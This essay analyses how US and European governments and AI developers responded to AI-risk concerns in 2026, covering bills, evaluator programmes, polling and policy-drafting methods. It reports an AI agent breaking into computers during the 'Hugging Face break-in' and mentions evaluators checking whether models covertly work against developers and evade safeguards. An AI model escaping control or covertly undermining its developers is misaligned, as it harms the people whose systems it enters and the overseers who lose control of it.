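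On Amodei's third step, the White House announced in September that it would set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this, but his essay is unlikely to be the reason the Chinese government agreed. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the essay an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A hotline could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it doesn't slow AI development.

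In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials. It has 120 days to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and companies, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

Developers also faced legal pressure from government. The law firm Crowell & Moring names the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission, congressional committees and state attorneys general as increasingly aggressive investigators of alleged harms from AI. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

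| Response | Is it binding? | Which requests it meets |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Part of Amodei's first two steps |
| Hotline with China | It doesn't bind developers | Part of his third step |
| Super Intelligence Force | Only on the officials who must report | None so far |
| Investigations by agencies and committees | They can often compel evidence, but they set no general rules | None |
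| California's lawsuit | A judgment would bind OpenAI | None |
| Developers' own evaluator programmes | No | Part of his first step |

### Did governments answer the appeals or the incidents?

Several of the bills in Congress predated the appeals. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, report incidents and accept independent audits. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, traces the bill to a discussion draft of 4 June, so neither the break-in nor the employees' statement can have inspired its main provisions. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates its introduction to 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure and five days before the statement.

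Two other members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Its sponsors, too, had probably started work before OpenAI's disclosure, since two days is very little time to write a bill and recruit support from the other party. In Kingdon's terms, they had a solution ready when the break-in opened a policy window.

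On 9 September two representatives announced a bill on standards for controlling AI agents, citing the Hugging Face break-in as the reason. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September.

The appeals may have made Congress move faster. On 14 September John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that Congress could put guardrails around AI's "more consequential threats" without losing the race. The next day, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But Reuters also linked the growing alarm in Washington to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned the week before and said publicly that the people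 building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

The break-in was also a common cause of developers' appeals and politicians' measures. CNN connected the employees' statement to it, Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons, and Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Politicians might have legislated in response to the break-in even if every developer had kept quiet. But it did so little visible damage that they might have dismissed it if developers had not told them how serious it was.

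The content of the measures is better evidence of what prompted them than their dates. A government worried about agents breaking into computers would want better monitoring, incident reports and a way to shut a model down. One persuaded by Amodei would also want to limit how fast developers advance. The accord commits companies to stopping their models from hacking, a plain reference to the summer's events, and sets no limit on speed. Trump, the official who addressed the call for a slowdown most directly, rejected it. The incidents therefore probably explain most of what the US government did. The accord's outside evaluators are the most likely exception, because Amodei and Altman had both promised something similar in the previous three weeks, though proposals for audits were already common.

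### Are the evaluators in place?

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive employee-like access. METR will publish its assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research is to find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. METR is examining alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

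Critics say this falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage employees who have something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

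Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning the pledge of 12 September. If he is right, the accord may have given OpenAI an easier promise to keep.

More than 100 researchers and others had proposed a stricter test on 18 September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would require evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose how much access they had, and do no other significant business with the developer. Whether Accenture meets the last condition depends on what other work it does for Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have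 little influence on the company's decisions. The accord does not oblige a company to delay a model because an evaluator objects.

### What the companies did themselves

Anthropic's main safety document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026, and under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down.

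The companies say that a developer that stops alone would lose its position and change little, because others would carry on. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. If Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down, both would have more time for safety work. But if only Anthropic did, OpenAI would reach the next generation of models first, without having done any extra safety work on them. Each company therefore has a reason to keep going whatever the other does. Amodei adds that a democracy that stopped might leave the most powerful AI to authoritarian states.

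He also argues that a careful company should stay near the front, because a leading company is best placed to start what he calls a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a responsible practice once it helps a company recruit staff or win customers. OpenAI's promise to match his commitment on evaluators is a fair example, though OpenAI has kept only part of the promise.

Each company has sometimes slowed its work without waiting for the other. Altman said that the break-in forced OpenAI to pause model training. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking account of the second essay, reports that Anthropic also now keeps a newly trained frontier model away from most research on future models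 for 14 days and has put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei considered six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

These delays show that a company can slow down alone for a while, but they were short, and companies can end such delays whenever they like. Competitors also kept releasing models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's call in September, but according to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

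Critics of the companies disagree about what is wrong with the appeals. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that a race to the top also speeds up the race to build dangerous AI, and that Amodei's idea of the top is "woefully inadequate". He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that applied to everyone, including China, since fear of being overtaken would then no longer be a reason to refuse. By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, suspects, as some critics did in 2023, that the rules would let the leading developers shut out smaller rivals. Others saw the September essay as marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public, although warning that its product might escape control would not obviously attract investors.

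The prisoner's dilemma is a reasonable excuse for not pausing indefinitely, but a poor one for restricting evaluators, who take up some staff time without stopping a training run. Mowshowitz suggests that the companies are protecting intellectual property. That is a legitimate interest, but banks let regulators see confidential information, and a confidentiality agreement would deal with much of the risk.

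### Bills for the next Congress

Senate negotiators spent September discussing a "duty of care", which would require developers to show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary could ask for proof and send in government auditors. The plan would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive package.

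The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the employees' request for a way to slow AI down. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work on a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. The bill had 11 bipartisan co-sponsors by 18 November (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026), but it was still pending. It would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Amodei, by contrast, wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

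A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further than any of the appeals. Introduced on the day of the UN briefing, it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was ready to regulate it. Amodei opposes a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". After Amodei's second essay, Casar replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Crowell & Moring's account of the frontier safety bills includes audits, shutdown powers and bans, but not embedded evaluators or Amodei's waiting period.

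Bills that Congress does not pass by early January lapse, and members have to introduce them again. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce his. New members of the next Congress will include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two frontier AI bills and wants federal safety requirements with independent verification and fines.

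Democrats won both houses in November, but the president can still veto their bills. Wiblin, who favours strong regulation, writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that they have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, they would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks that protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reporting and perhaps kill switches might attract that many. Of these measures, only a kill switch would slow AI development, and only if it were used.

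## Why concern often does not become a proposal

In autumn 2026 most American voters wanted stricter rules for AI, yet Congress had passed none by mid-November. Voters may care more about other issues, or may fear different harms. Remedies are hard to draft, and the drafting may leave out much of what people ask for. Companies resist new duties, and many politicians worry about falling behind China or legislating on weak evidence. Some of these reasons explain why nobody writes a proposal, while others better explain why a finished one fails.

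### Voters care more about other issues

WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac University poll in which nearly three-quarters of voters were more likely to back a candidate who supported stricter guardrails for AI. But voters judge candidates on many issues at once, and they give AI much less weight when pollsters ask about it alongside the others.

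Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters call AI very important to their vote, which places it eleventh of sixteen issues. The economy is first, at 84%. The 44% figure probably overstates AI's weight, because respondents could call any number of issues very important, and majorities did so for eight. Similarly, in an AP-NORC poll covered in Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, about 4 in 10 voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with about 8 in 10 for lowering the cost of living.

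Few people mention AI when they have to think of an issue themselves. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In both August and September 2026, 1% named computers or technology, and AI had no category of its own (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*). This was just after the Hugging Face break-in, when developers were calling for a slower pace. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters' top priorities at the end of October were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

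Legislators' beliefs about voters may matter as much as voters' actual views. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most in the midterm elections. Only 6% chose AI or data centres, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. Staff who expect an AI bill to win no votes have little electoral reason to spend months writing one.

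AI seems to have become more important to voters during 2026. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI was quickly gaining importance and already mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion. Pew's October figures only partly support this ranking, since AI was slightly above the environment (41%) but just below guns (45%) and abortion (46%). Democratic voters (54%) were much more likely than Republican voters (34%) to call AI very important.

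Opposition to data centres is stronger and less partisan. Pew found that 61% of voters dislike leaders who support building them nearby, while 8% like such leaders. Even among Republican voters, about three times as many dislike these leaders as like them. WSHU reports that leaders in Connecticut and New York have spoken out against data centres or approved moratoriums on them.

AI's low priority among voters is a good explanation for why Congress kept putting off AI legislation, but legislatures often pass laws that few voters think about. California passed SB 53 and the European Union passed its AI Act without AI being the main issue in an election. When voters are not paying attention, organised groups have more influence over whether a law passes and what it contains.

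### People fear different harms

Widespread concern is also less useful to a legislator if people are worried about different things. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the fears and hopes of 330 Americans, recruited to match the population by age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning, with those of the 100 people on Time magazine's 2023 list of the most influential figures in AI. The members of the public typed their answers into a website, and the researchers drew the influential figures' fears and hopes from the magazine's interviews. They grouped both sets into themes. The table gives the five most common themes and the number of times each occurred.

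| The public | Influential figures |
|---|---|
| Fewer jobs (144) | Fewer jobs (13) |
| Better social services, especially medicine (74) | Loss of privacy (12) |
| Irresponsible use (66) | Irresponsible use, and the need for regulation (11) |
| Higher productivity (65) | More innovation (10) |
| Misinformation (55) | Conflict between countries (8) |

Moreira and colleagues summarise the difference by saying that the public fears AI getting out of control, while influential figures emphasise regulation, "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money. Their own counts do not support this contrast very well, because job loss was the most common theme for both groups and loss of control is not among the public's five main themes. Interviews about people's work also cannot establish why they favour regulation.

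The study has better evidence that some influential figures' concerns differ more from the public's than others' do. Participants chose between pairs of statements drawn from 20 fears and 20 hopes of the influential figures, and their votes produced a public ranking. The researchers checked how highly each group's concerns ranked. Influential figures under 38 matched the public best, followed by academics and people who were not billionaires. Older figures matched it worst, and billionaires and Silicon Valley workers also matched it poorly. However, only 31% of the influential figures came from industry, so the results are limited evidence about developers in particular. Participants also had to read the views of at least five influential figures, which may have affected their votes.

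European specialists had different priorities again. In 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues asked a panel of policymakers, academics and others about the risks AI poses to democratic societies (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). Of those who replied, 55% chose concentration of power, 46% disinformation, 41% discrimination and 32% economic disruption.

Different fears about AI call for different kinds of law. A government might respond to lost jobs with retraining or taxes, to concentrated power with competition law, and to deepfakes with criminal law. Disagreement about harms makes it hard to unite people behind one bill, but it does not by itself explain why a government would do nothing. The government could pass several small bills or cover several concerns in one document, as Biden's 2023 executive order did with discrimination, workers and dangerous models.

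### Turning a worry into a duty

A person who writes "AI may escape control" to a ministry describes a danger but leaves all the legal decisions to someone else. Most individual comments on the American AI Action Plan were like this, according to the Institute for Progress's count. The table shows the decisions an official would have to make to turn this worry into a law. The answers are invented, except for the computing threshold, which comes from California's bills.

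| Decision | One possible answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What is an escape? | A model gains access to a computer without permission from its owner | A model that deceives its developer without leaving the developer's computers |
| Who has the duty? | The company that trained the model | A customer who gives the model too much access |
| Which models are covered? | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Smaller models that are good at hacking |
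| What must the company do? | Test for escape before connecting the model to an outside network, and report any escape | Escapes by methods that nobody thought to test |
| Who checks? | A government agency that can demand the test records | Developers in other countries |
| What if the company disobeys? | The agency suspends the model, and a court can impose a fine | Damage done before the agency finds out |

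Put together, the answers might produce this clause:

> From 1 January 2028, a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must, before connecting the model to any outside network, test whether the model will gain unauthorised access to computers. The company must give the results to the agency, and must report any unauthorised access within 72 hours of discovering it. If the company does not comply, the agency may suspend use of the model for up to 30 days, and a court may fine the company up to 2% of its annual revenue.

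Lawyers would still find gaps in the clause. It would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but it sets no standard for test environments, so it would not have prevented the break-in. A duty that began only when a model went on sale would not have covered the incident. An agency whose staff can understand the results also needs funding.

Each decision also creates opponents. Hardly anyone objects to saying that AI should stay under control, but a start-up may object to the threshold, a large developer to the suspension power, and a campaigner to the 30-day limit. This helps explain why the heads of three rival companies could all sign the 2023 extinction statement.

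Legislators often cannot work out the details of a proposal themselves. Leticia García Martínez of the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and reported that very few were up to date on AI and its risks. ControlAI later wrote the bill to ban superintelligence that Alex Sobel introduced in 2026.

Concern about a data centre is easier to turn into a proposal than concern about an AI model, because much of the legal work is already done. A resident can ask the local authority to refuse permission, which it already has the power to do. The building has an address and an owner, and nobody has to define a dangerous model. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, said towns have a right "under planning and zoning" to decide that a project is not appropriate.

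Drafting is difficult, which explains why so many comments and letters never become proposals. Governments have less of an excuse, because they employ people to write laws. Australian officials turned a general demand for preventive rules into ten guardrails within eight months of the government's promise to consult on them. The government then abandoned the guardrails, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Both proposals had already been drafted in detail, so the difficulty of drafting cannot be what stopped them.

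### What survives legal drafting

Some of what people ask for may disappear because it does not fit the form of a law. Lake (2026) tests this idea on the EU's AI Act in *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University. In 2020 the European Commission consulted the public on a white paper, an early policy document that set out problems and options. Of the 440 position papers that organisations and others submitted, Lake kept 326, removing those in unsuitable languages or with too little content.

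Lake wrote rules that searched each sentence for wording associated with themes such as innovation, rights or oversight. He gave explicit demands more weight than descriptions. About 9% of sentences matched a rule. He then sorted the papers into six groups by their priorities, and compared each group's mix of themes with those of the white paper and the final Act of 2024.

Every group's priorities were closer to the white paper than to the Act, but the difference was much larger for some groups than for others. It was smallest for the group concerned with technical governance, such as standards, risk categories and supervision. The group concerned with rights was in the middle. Some of its demands survived as bans on particular uses and duties of human oversight, while broader ethical arguments became less prominent. The difference was largest for the groups concerned with innovation and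 the needs of industry, even though companies and business associations wrote about 70% of the papers in the industry group.

Lake calls this "institutional filtering". A law has to specify who must do what and who supervises them, so a demand that already does this is easier to keep. A court would find little to enforce in "AI must respect human dignity", but it can apply the Act's ban on scoring citizens by their social behaviour, which expresses part of the same idea.

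This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Any law discusses authorities and procedures more than a white paper does, so papers about procedures will resemble the law more closely even if no policymaker read them. Lake acknowledges that he did not observe the negotiations and cannot show what caused the pattern. He also argues that the pattern was already present in the Commission's first draft of the Act, but he analysed only the white paper and the final text. His method measures which subjects a paper emphasises, not whether its author wanted more or less regulation.

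Liability does not fit the theory well. Courts routinely enforce liability rules, yet the theme shrank considerably between the white paper and the Act, probably because the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022. It decided to withdraw that proposal in 2025. In this case, the demand was suitable for a law and officials drafted one, but it failed for political reasons.

### Organised opposition

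Companies can spend far more to oppose a clause than most people can spend to write one. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta, which has many interests besides AI, spent more than $24 million in 2024. Lobbying records list the subjects and bills that lobbyists discussed, but not what they asked for, so they are poor evidence of what the money achieved.

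The industry has also begun to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025, had more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill on frontier AI. New York enacted a version of the bill anyway. But a campaign against one legislator can discourage others from introducing similar bills, an effect that legislative records don't show.

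Leading the Future says it supports a national framework for AI and opposes a patchwork of state laws. Companies also argue that legislators need advice from people who build the technology. They sometimes do, as Anthropic's corrections to SB 1047 showed, and a company is entitled to oppose a law it considers harmful. The industry is not united. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

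In a 2024 study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what officials regard as the problem, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. If the experts are right, companies can prevent a proposal from being written as well as defeat one that exists. But the interviews record experts' opinions and don't measure effects on laws. Lake also found that the industry group's priorities were among those that lost the most ground between the white paper and the final AI Act, which suggests that spending on lobbying doesn't simply get the industry the policies it wants.

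### China and uncertain evidence

Opponents of strict rules often argue that the United States is in a race with China. In their view, if a law delayed American developers by a year, Chinese developers would build dangerous AI anyway, and an authoritarian government would gain the lead in a technology with great military and economic value. Ted Cruz made this argument when he questioned Altman in 2025, and Amodei accepts part of it even though he wants to slow down.

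The race argument is strongest against a long pause by one country and much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which takes some staff time but does not stop anyone from training a model. China also regulates its own developers and has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023. Ojanen and colleagues note that leading AI companies often use talk of a race to argue against regulation, though this does not make the argument wrong.

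The panel was fairly sceptical that regulation drives business away. Asked whether the EU's approach would hinder innovation and lead companies, investors and skilled workers to go elsewhere, 46% thought this unlikely and 19% likely, with the rest in between. But only two of the 22 participants in that round came from industry, and people in industry may know more about where companies plan to invest.

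Other opponents think it is too early to legislate. They argue that a rule based on guesses may burden harmless products and miss dangerous ones, and that a legislature may take years to correct it. Newsom gave a similar reason when he vetoed SB 1047. But the British scholar David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that a new technology's effects are hard to predict until people use it widely, and that by then it is hard to control. One of the European experts said that the AI Act took years to write and that many people still considered it premature.

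Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to adopt rules that produce information, such as testing and incident-reporting requirements, before rules that depend on information policymakers don't yet have. California did roughly this in SB 53. Uncertainty does not justify having no rules, particularly if companies hold most of the evidence and have no duty to share it.

### Methods for choosing between remedies

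*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to make it easier to get from public concern to a shortlist of policies. The method combines the public's preferences with experts' estimates of cost and a language model's estimates of harm. The researchers tested it on three harms that generative AI might cause through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensational news.

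The process has five steps:

1. Members of the public read short stories about a harm and suggest remedies, each of which names who should act and what they should do. One example is that news publishers should be open about any use of AI in their stories.
2. Members of the public rate how far they agree with each remedy, from 1 to 7, and how urgent it is, from 1 to 3. The two averages multiplied together give its public rating.
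3. Experts rate its cost from 1 to 3. If any expert considers it legally or technically impossible, it counts as unworkable.
4. A language model rewrites the stories as if a set of remedies were in force, and a model then rates how severe the harm is and how many people it affects, before and after.
5. A program searches for the sets with the best overall scores. It starts with random sets, combines the most successful ones, makes small random changes and repeats the process. It cannot check every set, because the 31 remedies for political manipulation alone allow over two billion combinations.

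The score for a set of remedies is:

score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public rating

The user chooses the weights α, β and γ. The researchers first rescale each quantity so that 0 is average. In this invented example, "equal weights" means that each weight is one third.

| Set of remedies | Harm reduction | Cost | Public rating | Score with equal weights | Score for harm reduction only |
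|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten measures | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| One disclosure rule | 0.0 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The disclosure rule wins if all three quantities matter equally, and the ten measures win if only harm matters. The real results followed the same pattern. The program chose one or two remedies with equal weights, and between seven and 15 with harm reduction alone. When it ignored cost, 67% of the sets it chose included at least one unworkable remedy, in one case a ban on using AI to misrepresent the facts.

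Barnett and colleagues have shown that the method makes such trade-offs visible, but not that it finds good policies. The formula adds up the costs of all the remedies in a set but averages their public ratings, so it favours short lists. The estimates of harm reduction come from a model's ratings of fictional stories. One or two remedies cut the estimated severity by 1.28 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.76 for the much longer lists. The short lists may score this well because a model asked to imagine a policy tends to write a happier story whatever the policy is. The researchers supplied the cost estimates, and no policymaker has tested the method.

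The method also does not produce a full proposal, because its remedies specify who should do what, but not by when or who would enforce it. The researchers suggest that governments could ask experts to remove unworkable remedies, run the program, have experts estimate the costs and then let the public vote on what remains, though officials would still have to draft the clause.

Ojanen and colleagues used a policy Delphi, which collects arguments for and against different options. It is better suited to finding out where specialists disagree than a traditional Delphi study, in which experts answer questionnaires anonymously over several rounds, see a summary of the group's answers each time, and move towards a shared forecast. Of the 203 people the researchers invited, 29 took part in at least one of two rounds.

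The panel rated many options by how desirable and how likely they were, and there was a large gap between the two ratings. Strong global institutions for governing AI by 2030 were rated desirable by 86% of those who answered, but likely by only 28%. The panel also wanted more citizen participation in the EU but doubted it would happen. When the experts had to rank their priorities, they put it last.

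The panel agreed most about enforcement. Asked what would keep European AI rules effective as the technology changed, 84% rated money and staff for the enforcing authorities as important, compared with 61% for a definition of AI that did not depend on particular technologies, which EU officials have emphasised. The panel also rejected continued reliance on self-regulation, by 80% to 10%, though only one person from industry took part in that round.

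The study shows that a policy Delphi can separate what experts want from what they expect and direct attention to practical matters such as enforcement budgets. It did not measure whether the experts changed their minds, because the second round included new people and did not give participants the full results of the first. There is no evidence yet that the study has affected EU policy. One participant thought citizen participation mattered, but that defining the mechanisms it would feed into mattered more.
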